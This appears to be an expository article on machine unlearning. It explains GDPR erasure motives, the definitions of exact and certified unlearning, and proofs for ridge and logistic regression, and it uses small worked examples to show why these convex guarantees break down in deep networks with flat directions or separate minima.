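# Why removing training data is harder in deep networks than in linear and logistic models

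## What unlearning asks for, and what a loss landscape is

Machine unlearning means turning a trained model into the one its developers would have got by training without some of the data. Fast methods with mathematical guarantees exist for simple models such as linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs, and logistic regression, which turns such a sum into a probability. For deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind image recognition and chatbots, Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) call the situation "considerably murkier" in *Attribute-to-Delete*, because methods with guarantees tend to reduce accuracy substantially or require changes to the training process. The usual explanation for the difference concerns the shape of the function that training minimises.

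A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its weights. For an input x, a model with weights w computes an output f(x; w), and a loss function ℓ scores how far that output lies from the correct answer y. The training loss is the average score over the n examples in the training data D:

L(w) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Training is a search for weights that make this average small. The data to be removed is called the forget set, and the rest is the retain set. Researchers judge unlearning by comparing its result with the retrained model, which is trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

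### Why anyone wants data out of a model

The field began for a legal reason. *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) obliges an organisation to erase a person's data "without undue delay" on any of six grounds, including withdrawn consent and unlawful processing, with five exceptions, such as freedom of expression. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the authorities that enforce the regulation, has reported on how 764 organisations handle such requests. Its report, *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), lists this right among the most frequently exercised data protection rights.

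Deleting a record from a database does not change a model already trained on it. According to the EDPB's (2024) opinion on AI models, regulators can order a developer that has processed personal data unlawfully to erase the offending part of the dataset. Where that is impossible, they can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the measure is proportionate. In judging proportionality, they may consider what the developer could do to repair the damage, such as retraining the model.

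Other motives for unlearning have little to do with privacy. Georgiev and colleagues mention removing toxic data, outdated data, copyrighted material in generative models, and poisoned data, which an attacker has planted to corrupt the model.

Retraining would deal with all of these cases, but it is expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million on computing in 2024 for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. That was roughly a tenth of the company's spending on research computing. Retraining would not have to repeat most of the rest, which went largely to experiments and synthetic data. But deletion requests keep arriving, and a developer who retrained for each one would have to pay for another final run.

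A retrained model may still give correct answers about the examples in the forget set. If the forget set holds two pictures of circles and the retain set holds many more, a network trained on the retain set will probably recognise the two missing circles because it generalises. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such cases with a photo of a cat labelled "chair". A network can reproduce that label if it was trained on the photo, but would not otherwise. The paper uses a memorisation score, which is the probability that the model predicts an example's label when the example is in the training data, minus that probability when it is not. The score is high for the mislabelled cat and low for the circles.

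A deletion method should therefore remove only the extra knowledge that came from training on the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues prefer to call this "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, including its traces in examples outside the forget set. Deletion requests call for untraining, which is also what the standard formal definition of "unlearning" describes.

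### Exact and certified unlearning

Training a network twice on the same data normally gives two different sets of weights. A seed fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, so changing the seed slightly changes the result. "The retrained model" therefore means a probability distribution over models, and definitions of unlearning compare distributions.

Let F be the forget set, R the retain set, A the training algorithm and U the unlearning algorithm. U starts from A(D), the model trained on the full dataset D. Exact unlearning requires the output of U to have the same distribution as A(R) for every forget set. Retraining from scratch on R trivially meets this requirement.

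Certified unlearning relaxes "the same" to "provably almost the same". Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, defined it under the name certified removal. They took the yardstick from differential privacy, a standard for limiting how much the output of a computation can reveal about any single record. For every set S of possible models, two inequalities must hold:

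Pr(U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(A(R) ∈ S) + δ

Pr(A(R) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S) + δ

Two distributions that satisfy both are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the factor e^ε is about 1.105. If retraining produces a model in S in 10% of runs, unlearning must then do so in 9.05% to 11.05% of runs. If a fair coin toss decides which procedure is used, someone who receives the resulting model can identify the procedure at most 52.5% of the time. The guarantee is much weaker at ε = 1, where that limit is 73%. The number δ is a small allowance for outcomes in which the ratio bound fails. When ε and δ are both zero, the definition reduces to exact unlearning.

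Getting close to the retrained weights is not enough for unlearning, because a small difference can still reveal that an example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues show this with a linear model in which each training example switches on its own input, so weight i is nonzero only if example i was in the training data. A removal method that shrinks this weight from 5 to 0.001 comes very close to the retrained model, but anyone who looks at the weight can tell that the example was there. Certified methods therefore add random noise to hide such small leftovers.

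A(R) is one possible standard. *Attribute-to-Delete* points out that any useful distribution of models would serve, provided it does not depend on the forget set, and *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) accordingly refers to closeness to "a suitable retraining procedure". The exact procedure matters when reading a theorem, because a certificate can hold relative to training that is noisier or less accurate than a developer would normally use. Whichever procedure is used, checking a certificate by experiment is hard because it would mean comparing two distributions over millions or billions of weights. Experimenters usually compare the models' outputs instead.

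### The loss landscape

The training loss is a single number for each setting of the weights. It forms a landscape in which the weights are map coordinates and the loss is altitude. A large network has billions of weights, but one is enough to show the shapes that matter here.

A model with a single weight w outputs w for every input and is trained on four numbers, 1, 2, 3 and 10. With squared error, the training loss is the average of (w − y)² over the four numbers y. The graph of this loss is a bowl with its bottom at the mean of the numbers, w = 4. Removing the 10 moves the bottom to w = 2. We can calculate this from the old mean, the number of points and the removed value, without going back to the other three numbers: (4 × 4 − 10) / 3 = 2.

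The bowl is strongly convex: it curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount, so it has exactly one minimum. A convex loss never curves downward, but it may have a flat floor, where every point is a minimum. A non-convex loss curves downward somewhere. For example, suppose the model outputs w² instead of w. The best output for the four numbers is still 4, but both w = 2 and w = −2 produce it. The graph looks like a rounded W, with two equally deep valleys and a hill between them at w = 0.

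Training algorithms look for low ground by gradient descent. At each step the algorithm computes the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves the weights a short way downhill:

new w = w − η · slope

where η sets the size of the step. In the bowl, with a start at 0 and η = 0.1, the weight moves to 0.8, then to 1.44, and closes in on 4. A start at 100 leads to the same place. In the W, with small steps, a start to the right of zero leads to 2 and a start to the left leads to −2. Deep networks usually train by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope at each step from a small batch of examples, so that the order of the data also affects the route.

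Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. With one weight, it is the second derivative of the loss. It equals 2 everywhere in the bowl and 12w² − 16 in the W, which is 32 at the bottom of either valley and −16 at the top of the hill. With many weights, the second derivatives form a square table called the Hessian, which has a row and a column for each weight and gives the curvature in any direction. The slope and the Hessian at a point give a quadratic approximation of the loss around it. This approximation is exact at any distance for the bowl but accurate only nearby for the W, because a quadratic fitted at w = 2 is a single bowl with no hill or second valley.

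Deep networks are usually also over-parameterised, meaning that they have more weights than the data can determine. This property is separate from non-convexity. For example, if a model outputs the sum of two weights, a + b, every pair that adds up to 4 fits the four numbers equally well. The loss landscape is then a straight trench, which is convex but has no unique minimum. The curvature is zero along the floor of the trench, so the Hessian has no inverse, and the standard removal formulas need that inverse.

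Developers can fix this with regularisation, which adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss. A small multiple of a² + b² bends the floor of the trench upward and leaves one minimum, where a and b are equal and a little below 2. Theorems about unlearning in linear and logistic models rely on penalties of this kind. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) assumes a convex loss and a strongly convex penalty so that a unique minimum exists.

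### The case against non-convexity

In *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* (2021), Golatkar, Achille and colleagues wrote that removing information from the weights of a standard convolutional network, a common type of image-recognition model, was still an open problem. They attributed this mainly to the highly non-convex loss landscape, which makes it hard to model how a particular sample influences the path of training and the final weights. They added that small changes in the data can cause large changes in the weights. Much of the later literature repeats this explanation. They avoided the difficulty by training a linear approximation of the network on the data that might need to be removed.

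In *SoK*, a review of 187 works on keeping data out of models or removing it afterwards, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) still call non-convexity "a key barrier" to certified unlearning. Their tally of approximate unlearning methods has 98 entries with no guarantee, 14 with a guarantee for convex losses and 11 with one for non-convex losses.

As an explanation, though, "non-convexity" covers several difficulties that can occur separately, and the W-shaped landscape is simple enough to pull them apart.

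Under strong convexity, the loss on the retain set has a single minimum where every successful retraining ends, so unlearning has one target. A loss with two minima, such as the W, can still allow exact unlearning. Removing the 10 moves the W's minima from 2 and −2 to about 1.41 and −1.41. Suppose that half of all seeds start training on the left and half on the right. A method that starts from the trained weight and follows the slope down to the nearest new minimum will end on each side half the time, and so will retraining. The two distributions are identical, so the method counts as exact unlearning.

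The removal formulas for linear models compute the change in the weights locally, from the slope and curvature of the loss at the trained weights. *IMU* (2025) describes such estimates of a data point's influence as well defined for linear models, because of convexity, but poorly understood in deep networks. In the W-shaped landscape, a local calculation has a good chance of working if the old and new minima are in the same valley. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* says its proof strategy should extend to some non-convex losses under a similar condition. The new minimum must lie in the region from which gradient descent on the full data leads to the old one, and the loss must be strongly convex throughout that region. The paper leaves open whether this condition holds for transformers, the networks behind language models, or for multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of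 deep network.

The path of training can matter. Suppose the forget set also contains a point of another kind, whose loss falls so steeply as w increases that it tilts the whole W and the left valley disappears. Training now ends on the right from every starting point. Removing the forget set restores the left valley, but a method that moves downhill from the trained weight stays on the right, whereas retraining ends on the left in half of all runs. Let S be the set of negative weights. The second inequality in the definition then becomes 0.5 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which is false for every ε unless δ is at least one half. The weight that the method returns is still at the bottom of a valley, and retraining would have produced it half the time, so no one could detect the failure from its slope and curvature. The model's outputs on the retain set are no help either, because w and −w have the same square.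 Only someone with access to the weights could exploit the difference.

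## Proofs for linear and logistic models: removal with a single minimum

A strongly convex loss has exactly one minimum before a deletion and one after it. An unlearning method has to move the weights from the old minimum to the new one, and a proof has to bound how far from the new minimum they end up. These proofs use three properties. Strong convexity sets a lower bound on the curvature. Smoothness sets an upper bound on the curvature, or on how quickly it changes between nearby weights. The third property is that training has reached an exact minimum, where the gradient is zero. Italics mark the lines of each proof that depend on one of these properties.

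### Ridge regression: one step reaches the retrained model

Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights. It minimises

J(w) = ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² + ½ λ‖w‖²

The errors are summed rather than averaged, so the penalty keeps its size when a point leaves. Take a model with one weight, λ = 1 and three data points (x, y): (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6). The slope of J is

(1 + 4 + 9 + 1)·w − (1 + 4 + 18) = 15w − 23

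and the minimum is at w = 23/15 ≈ 1.533. Deleting (3, 6) changes the slope to 6w − 5 and moves the minimum to 5/6 ≈ 0.833.

A Newton step gets there directly. It divides the slope of the retain-set loss by the curvature of that loss and subtracts the result from the weight. At the old minimum the retain-set slope is 6 × 1.533 − 5 = 4.2 and the curvature is 6, so the new weight is 1.533 − 4.2/6 = 0.833. This is exactly the retrained model. The same holds with any number of weights:

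1. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the retained inputs and y the list of retained answers. The gradient of the retain-set loss is H_R·w − Xᵀy, where H_R = XᵀX + λI is its Hessian.
2. H_R has an inverse, because the penalty adds λ to the curvature in every direction. *Strong convexity.*
3. The Newton step gives w − H_R⁻¹(H_R·w − Xᵀy) = H_R⁻¹Xᵀy, because the Hessian is the same everywhere. *Smoothness, in its extreme form: the curvature does not change at all.*
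4. The gradient is zero at this point, and no other point is a minimum. *Strong convexity.*

The starting weight cancels in line 3, so a step from w = 100 would also land on 0.833. Starting at the exact full-data minimum matters only for a shortcut. All the slopes add up to zero there, and the deleted point's slope is 3 × (3 × 1.533 − 6) = −4.2, so the retain-set slope is 4.2. A developer who has stored the full curvature, 15, can subtract the deleted point's share, 9, and take the whole step without looking at the retained data.

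### The influence function

An influence function replaces the retain-set Hessian with the full one. In the example it divides by 15 instead of 6 and gives 1.533 − 4.2/15 = 1.253, which covers only 40% of the distance to the retrained model. The formula comes from treating deletion as a gradual process:

1. Let ℓ be the loss on the deleted point, and let w(s) minimise J(w) − s·ℓ(w). At s = 0 the point has its full weight in training, and at s = 1 it has gone.
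2. The gradient is zero at each of these minima: ∇J(w(s)) − s·∇ℓ(w(s)) = 0. *Exact minimum.*
3. By the implicit function theorem, this equation defines a single smooth curve w(s) near s = 0, provided that the second derivatives are continuous and the Hessian H of J has an inverse. *Smoothness and strong convexity.*
4. Differentiating the equation at s = 0 gives H·w′(0) = ∇ℓ(w(0)), so w′(0) = H⁻¹∇ℓ(w(0)).
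5. Following this initial direction as far as s = 1 gives the estimate w(1) ≈ w(0) + H⁻¹∇ℓ(w(0)).

The theorem is local and needs only an invertible Hessian, which practitioners secure for networks by damping. Line 5 relies on something more, namely that the curve continues unbroken to s = 1 and ends at the retrained model. Here it does, because J − s·ℓ is a blend of the full loss and the retain-set loss, and a blend of two strongly convex functions has one minimum too. *Strong convexity.*

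In the example, the curve is w(s) = (23 − 18s)/(15 − 9s). Its slope is −0.28 at the start and −1.75 at the end, because the curvature drops from 15 to 6 as the point's weight falls to zero. The influence function assumes the initial slope holds throughout, so it underestimates the change in w.

In ridge regression, the true change equals the influence estimate divided by 1 − h, where h = xᵀH⁻¹x is the deleted point's leverage. In the example, h is 9/15 = 0.6. The leverages of all the training points add up to at most the number of weights, so with 100 weights and 100,000 points they average at most 0.001, and the two methods give nearly the same result. Papers differ in how they use the term "influence function". Guo and colleagues use it for the Newton step with the retain-set Hessian.

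### Logistic regression: the step becomes approximate

In logistic regression, each label y is +1 or −1, and the loss on a point is log(1 + e^(−y·w·x)). With one weight, the curvature of this loss is x²·p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Since p depends on w, so does the curvature, and a quadratic approximation of the loss is no longer exact.

Take the points (1, +1), (2, +1) and (3, −1) with a penalty of ½w². The full-data minimum is exactly w = 0, where every p is one half. After the deletion of the third point, the retain-set slope at 0 is −1.5 and the curvature is 2.25. The results are:

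| Method | Weight |
|---|---|
| Influence function (full curvature, 4.5) | 0.333 |
| One Newton step | 0.667 |
| Two Newton steps | 0.714 |
| Retrained model | 0.715 |

The first Newton step stops short of the minimum because the curvature decreases along the way. The slope is still about −0.09 where the step ends, whereas it is zero at the retrained model.

Without the penalty, the loss on the three points in this example would still have its minimum at 0, but no finite weight would minimise the loss on the two that remain after the deletion. Both have positive inputs and the label +1, so their loss keeps falling towards zero as w grows. This happens whenever some setting of the weights puts every training point on the correct side, because doubling the weights then lowers the loss on every point. A squared penalty guarantees a finite minimum because it grows without limit, and it also makes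 the minimum unique, as in the earlier a + b example.

### Certified removal with a Newton step

Guo and colleagues turned the Newton step into a method with a certificate. Their training loss adds up the losses on n points and a penalty of ½λn‖w‖², so deleting a point also deletes its share of the penalty. Let w* be the trained weights, H the retain-set Hessian at w*, and Δ the gradient contributed by the deleted point and its share of the penalty. The updated weights are w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ. The proof bounds the gradient that remains at w⁻, given that no single point's loss has a slope above C, that its curvature changes by at most γ per unit of distance, and that no input is longer than 1:

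1. The full gradient at w* is zero, so the retain-set gradient there is −Δ. *Exact minimum.*
2. H has an inverse, because the curvature is at least λ(n − 1) in every direction. *Strong convexity.*
3. After the step, the remaining gradient is (H̄ − H)H⁻¹Δ, where H̄ is the average Hessian along the line from w* to w⁻. *Smoothness.*
4. The Hessian changes by at most γ(n − 1) times the length of the step, so the remaining gradient is at most γ(n − 1)‖H⁻¹Δ‖². *Smoothness.*
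5. A zero gradient at w* also implies that ‖w*‖ is at most C/λ, which makes ‖Δ‖ at most 2C. *Exact minimum.*
6. Dividing by the curvature floor shows that the step is no longer than 2C/(λ(n − 1)). *Strong convexity.*
7. Together, lines 4 and 6 bound the remaining gradient by 4γC²/(λ²(n − 1)).

For ridge regression, γ is zero, so no gradient remains after the removal step. For logistic regression, Guo and colleagues use C = 1 and γ = ¼, which bounds the remaining gradient by 1/(λ²(n − 1)). Because the objective is strongly convex, dividing this bound by the minimum curvature, λ(n − 1), bounds the distance from the retrained weights by 1/(λ³(n − 1)²). With about 100,000 points and λ = 0.01, this distance is at most 0.0001. A penalty ten times weaker raises the bound a thousandfold, to 0.1.

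The method hides the remaining gradient with noise. Training minimises the loss plus a random linear term b·w, where b is a list of random numbers drawn once before training:

1. After the Newton step, let u be the remaining gradient of the noisy retain-set loss, and r an upper bound on its length.
2. Replacing b with b − u in that loss makes its gradient at w⁻ exactly zero, so w⁻ is the only minimum of the altered loss. *Strong convexity.*
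3. Hence w⁻ is the very model that retraining would have produced if it had drawn b − u instead of b. *Exact minimum, this time of the retraining run.*
4. If shifting the noise by up to r changes its probability density by a factor of at most e^ε, the distributions of the two models also differ by at most that factor.

Gaussian noise with standard deviation c·r/ε has this property except with a small probability δ = 1.5·e^(−c²/2). For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the standard deviation must be about 4.4 times r, the bound on the remaining gradient.

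The noise that the developer chooses at training time sets a limit on the total of the bounds on the remaining gradients. Each deletion adds to this total, and the model has to be retrained when the limit is reached. The general bound is too pessimistic for tracking this total, so Guo and colleagues compute a second bound from the actual data and the actual step. In their experiments, the second bound was several orders of magnitude lower than the general one but still far above the true remaining gradient.

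The first test of the method used a logistic model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s. Deleting a digit took 0.04 seconds, while training took 15.6 seconds. The digits that required the largest updates were oddly shaped, while removing typical 3s and 8s hardly changed the weights. The slowest step is inverting the Hessian, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of weights.

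### A linear layer on frozen network features

Many applications run their inputs through a pretrained deep network and train only a linear model on its outputs. If the network's weights stay frozen, those outputs are fixed inputs to the linear model, so the convex proof applies to this last layer.

Guo and colleagues tried this on a million scene photographs from the LSUN dataset, using features from a network trained on a billion Instagram images. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3% when they chose a penalty and noise level that allowed more than 10,000 deletions at ε = 1. Each deletion took about half a second, compared with about two minutes for training.

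The certificate covers only the linear layer. If a deleted photograph was also used to train the frozen network, its influence there would remain. Guo and colleagues therefore assume that the network's training data are public and will never need removal. For private data, they propose training the network with differential privacy and adding its ε and δ to those of the linear layer. On photographs of house numbers, with ε ≈ 0.1 and ten supported deletions, this combination reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

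### Gradient descent from the old weights

*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) uses only gradients, so it doesn't need the Hessian that a Newton step requires. After each deletion, the algorithm starts from the current weights, takes a fixed number I of gradient descent steps on the retain set, and adds Gaussian noise before publishing the model. This works because gradient descent on a strongly convex, smooth loss approaches the same minimum from any starting point.

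Suppose the loss on each point has curvature between μ and M everywhere and a slope of at most C. A strongly convex loss gets steeper without limit as the weights move away from its minimum, so the bound C can hold only if the weights stay within a bounded region. Neel and colleagues restrict the weights to such a region.

The first step is to show that a deletion barely moves the minimum:

1. At the retrained minimum the slopes of the retained points cancel, so the slope of the full average loss comes from the deleted point alone and is at most C/n. *Exact minimum.*
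2. A point where the slope is at most C/n lies within C/(μn) of the full-data minimum. *Strong convexity.*

This calculation gives the exact movement in the four-number example, where deleting the 10 moved the best weight from 4 to 2. The deleted point's slope at w = 2 is −16, and 16/(2 × 4) = 2. Neel and colleagues state the bound with a looser constant, as 2C/(μn), or 4C/(μn) if up to half of the data may eventually be deleted.

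The second step concerns the speed of descent. With a suitable step size, each gradient step multiplies the distance to the minimum by at most

ρ = (M − μ)/(M + μ)

which is less than 1. *Strong convexity and smoothness.* If M is nine times μ, then ρ = 0.8, and twenty steps reduce the distance to about 1% of its initial value.

The rest of the proof combines the two:

1. Let e be the distance between the current weights and the current minimum. After a deletion, the distance to the new minimum is at most e + 4C/(μn). *Strong convexity.*
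2. After I steps it is at most ρ^I·(e + 4C/(μn)). *Strong convexity and smoothness.*
3. If e was no larger than E = (4C/(μn))·ρ^I/(1 − ρ^I) before the deletion, it is no larger than E afterwards, and so on for any number of deletions.
4. Retraining from an arbitrary start for long enough also ends within E of the same minimum. *Strong convexity and smoothness.*
5. The two results therefore lie within 2E of each other, and Gaussian noise scaled to that distance makes them (ε, δ)-indistinguishable.

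Unlike the proof of Guo and colleagues, the proof of Neel and colleagues does not require training to reach the minimum exactly, and the error does not build up from one deletion to the next. However, the basic version of their method keeps the noise-free weights secret and publishes only noisy copies. They also give a version without secrets, which takes somewhat more steps because it has to start each update from the noisy weights.

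For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, they add a squared penalty. A large penalty reduces the noise the certificate requires, but it moves the minimum away from the weights that fit the data best. They found no useful version without secrets for this case.

The time saved is modest. Retraining from scratch to the same accuracy takes more passes through the data, but the number of extra passes grows only with the logarithm of n, because descent on such a loss converges quickly even from a distant starting point.

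### How many points can a model lose?

Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, asked how many training points a developer can delete before the model becomes noticeably worse on new data. They defined this limit as the largest number of deletions, k, for which the expected loss on new data stays within 0.01 of the lowest achievable value. Even exact unlearning has such a limit. Suppose a model estimates the average of fair coin flips recorded as 0 or 1, and everyone who recorded a 1 asks for deletion. Exact unlearning then returns 0, although the expected average of new flips is one half.

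Their method is again a Newton step followed by noise. It stores the Hessian at training time and subtracts the contribution of the deleted points, so the retained data need not be kept. An argument like that of Guo and colleagues, for an average loss with at least μ of curvature, gives the error for k deletions:

1. The retain-set slope at the old minimum comes from the deleted points and is at most kC/(n − k). *Exact minimum.*
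2. The Newton step is therefore no longer than kC/(μ(n − k)). *Strong convexity.*
3. The slope left after the step is at most ½γ times the square of its length. *Smoothness.*
4. Dividing by μ again, the distance to the retrained minimum is at most γC²k²/(2μ³(n − k)²). *Strong convexity.*

If k is at most n/2, this is at most 2γC²k²/(μ³n²), the bound in the paper. Sekhari and colleagues show that training doesn't have to reach the exact minimum in line 1, as long as it comes within about 1/n² of it.

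The noise must match this distance in each of the d weights, so its total length grows with √d·k²/n². It stays small while k is below roughly n/d^(1/4). A method based on differential privacy alone hides deletions in advance, without using the deleted points. Its noise must cover the whole movement of the minimum, which is proportional to k/n, and this limits k to about n/√d. For a million points and 10,000 weights, ignoring constants, the first limit is 100,000 deletions and the second is 10,000. Huang and Canonne, in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023), later proved upper and lower bounds for methods that work without such stored information, and the number of deletions allowed still falls as a power of d.

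### Limits on accuracy

Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, in *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024), argued that under strong convexity and smoothness the number of deletable points need not shrink as the model's dimension d grows. Like Neel and colleagues, they start from the trained weights, approximately minimise the retain-set loss and add noise. Each extra minimisation step reduces the required noise by a constant factor, so a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of d can offset the extra noise that a larger d requires.

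In *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026) found and corrected an error in the original proof. The error was to treat the slope of the expected loss on new data as zero at the minimum of the training loss, but the two losses generally have different minima. The corrected bound still does not depend on d.

Regehr and colleagues also determined how accurate any unlearning method can be under these assumptions. They measure the excess loss, the gap between the expected loss on new data and its lowest achievable value. The rates below are for certificates with δ = 0 and leave out logarithms and constants that depend on the loss.

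| Method | Excess loss after up to k deletions |
|---|---|
| Differential privacy, no update | 1/n + d²k²/(ε²n²) |
| Retraining from scratch | 1/n + (k/n)² |
| Descent from the trained weights (Allouah and colleagues, corrected) | 1/n + (k/n)² |
| Newton step with noise (Sekhari and colleagues, sharper analysis) | 1/n + (k/n)² + d²k⁴/(ε²n⁴) |
| Best possible | 1/n + (k/n)²·e^(−2ε/(d + 2)) |

The 1/n term is the ordinary error from a finite sample. The proof determines the best possible rate up to a factor of M/μ, the ratio of the highest to the lowest curvature. Allowing a positive δ does not improve this rate.

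A method can beat retraining only if the certificate allows it to keep some information from the deleted points. The proof of the lower bound uses datasets that consist mostly of zeros, plus a few points that all lie in one unknown direction. Deleting those few points leaves only zeros, so the retrained model contains no information about the direction. A model that is hard to distinguish from the retrained one can therefore contain little information about it.

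With 1,000 weights and ε = 1, the exponential factor in the last row is 0.998, so the possible gain over retraining is negligible. The gain becomes large only when ε is well above the number of weights, and a certificate that weak gives no meaningful privacy. For useful certificates, unlearning can save time but cannot make the model much more accurate than retraining would, at least on the hardest problems of this kind. The optimal algorithm does not save time, because it computes the retrained minimum as one of its steps.

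### As many weights as data points

The bounds above assume that μ is fixed, but μ shrinks when the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of data points. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* shows this for ridge regression. If the inputs are scaled to keep the curvature of each point's loss bounded, the only curvature that loss is guaranteed to have in every direction comes from its share of the penalty, which is proportional to λ/n. The usual assumptions of fixed upper and lower limits on curvature then cannot both hold. In logistic regression, substituting μ = λ/n into the bound of Sekhari and colleagues turns k²/(μ³n²) into k²n/λ³, which grows with the dataset.

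Convexity alone therefore does not make deletion easy. For this setting, two groups of results from 2025 replace worst-case limits with bounds that hold for most randomly drawn datasets. Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, found that one Newton step with noise does not preserve accuracy even when a single point is deleted. Two steps are enough for any fixed number of deletions. More may be necessary if the number of deletions grows with n, and the proof covers growth slower than n^(1/3).

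*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* concludes instead that one Newton step suffices, for numbers of deletions that grow somewhat more slowly than n^(1/4). The difference comes from the noise and the form of the certificate. Zou and colleagues require a strict limit on probability ratios, with δ = 0, and use a type of Laplace noise whose typical length is d times the error it has to hide, divided by ε. The length of Gaussian noise grows only with √d, which makes it about a hundred times shorter for 10,000 weights. With the longer Laplace noise, the error has to be much smaller before the noise is added, and the second Newton step achieves that. Gaussian noise cannot satisfy the strict limit, so *Gaussian Certified Unlearning* requires instead that telling the unlearned model from the retrained one be at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves of width 1 whose centres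 are ε apart.

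## Where the convex proofs fail for deep networks

Deep networks can lack every property that the convex proofs rely on. Each missing property causes a different kind of error, and examples with only one or two weights can show these errors.

### Flat directions

A linear model with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its two training points are the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0), both with target 2. Only the weights (2, 0) fit both points. After deleting the second point, every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits perfectly.

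Suppose the developer now continues training on the retain set from the old weights, which is called a warm start. The loss at (2, 0) is zero, so the gradient is zero and the weights do not move. A cold start instead retrains from fresh weights at (0, 0). Both components of the retained input equal 1, so every gradient step changes the two weights by the same amount, and training ends at (1, 1). On the deleted input, the retrained model outputs 1, while the warm-started model still outputs 2, the deleted point's exact target.

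A Newton step and an influence function also leave the weights at (2, 0), because both start from slopes that are zero here. Gradually lowering the deleted point's weight in the loss doesn't help, because (2, 0) remains the only minimum until that weight reaches zero, when the rest of the line also minimizes the loss. Noise could hide the deleted point's remaining influence, but it would have to mask the distance of about 1.4 between (2, 0) and (1, 1). At ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, that takes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 6, three times the larger model weight.

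The loss in this example is convex before and after the deletion, but having more than one minimum is enough to make the method fail. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) explains that, for quadratic losses in general, gradient descent ends at the minimum nearest to its starting point. Here, gradient descent goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but stays at (2, 0) if it starts there, because that point is already a minimum.

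Over-parameterised networks can often fit all their training data. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) proves that this defeats a family of unlearning methods when the fit is exact. These methods take the gradients of the loss at the trained weights, rescale them (for instance with an inverse Hessian) and add random noise with mean zero. Each training point's gradient is zero at an exact fit, so the update adds only noise. Under cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the fit is never exact at finite weights, so the gradients are small but not zero.

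Block and colleagues also show why the old weights reveal information about the deleted data. In a linear model, gradient descent from zero only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the trained weights lie in the span of those inputs, including the ones in the forget set. In the two-weight example, a model trained on (1, 1) alone would have equal weights, so weights of (2, 0) mean there was another training point.

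Their remedy is to target the minimum with the smallest weights and to move towards it only in directions that leave the outputs on the retain set unchanged. In the example, this moves the weights along the line from (2, 0) to (1, 1), which is where a cold start from zero would end. A cold start from (1, 0) would end at (1.5, 0.5) instead, so the remedy matches retraining only if retraining also favours the smallest weights.

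The remedy is approximate for nonlinear networks. Block and colleagues trained a small network on points from a sine curve, together with a forget set whose targets were all 1.5, and measured the largest gap between the unlearned model and the sine curve. After 100 passes through the data, the median gap was 1.85 for continued training on the retain set and 1.07 for their method. After 1,000 passes, the gaps were 1.58 and 0.84. Neither method recovered the sine curve well, since the curve ranges only from −1 to 1.

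A squared penalty removes the flat direction in principle. With a penalty of ½ · 0.01 · (w₁² + w₂²) added to a loss of half the squared error, the total loss on the retain set has one minimum, at about (0.995, 0.995), and a Newton step reaches it exactly. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 corrects the sum of the two weights almost at once, but it needs about 138 steps to halve the difference between them, and that difference reveals the deleted point.

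*How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) reports that extra weights can help unlearning when the evaluation is based on the model's performance. But a performance test can fail to detect the problem in the two-weight example, where (2, 0) and (1, 1) give the same answer on the retained point.

### Separate minima

Along a flat direction, the old weights and the retrained ones are connected by weights that fit equally well. Other landscapes have a hill in between. Suppose that the retained points together have the loss (w² − 1)² + 0.1w and that the deleted point contributes −0.2w. The full loss is then (w² − 1)² − 0.1w. Both losses have two valleys, but the deletion changes which one is deeper:

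| | Left minimum | Right minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Full data | w = −0.987, loss 0.099 | w = 1.012, loss −0.101 |
| Retain set | w = −1.012, loss −0.101 | w = 0.987, loss 0.099 |

A model trained to the lowest point has w = 1.012. The retain-set slope there is 0.2 and the curvature is about 8.3, so a Newton step moves the weight to 0.988. A second step reaches 0.987, the bottom of the same valley. The lowest minimum is now on the other side, at −1.012, which the local slope and curvature do not show.

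Whether this counts as a failure depends on where retraining would have ended, which depends on its starting point. The top of the hill is at −0.025 for the full data and at 0.025 for the retain set. If every run starts at 0 and takes small steps, the original run moves right and retraining moves left, so the local method always ends in the wrong valley.

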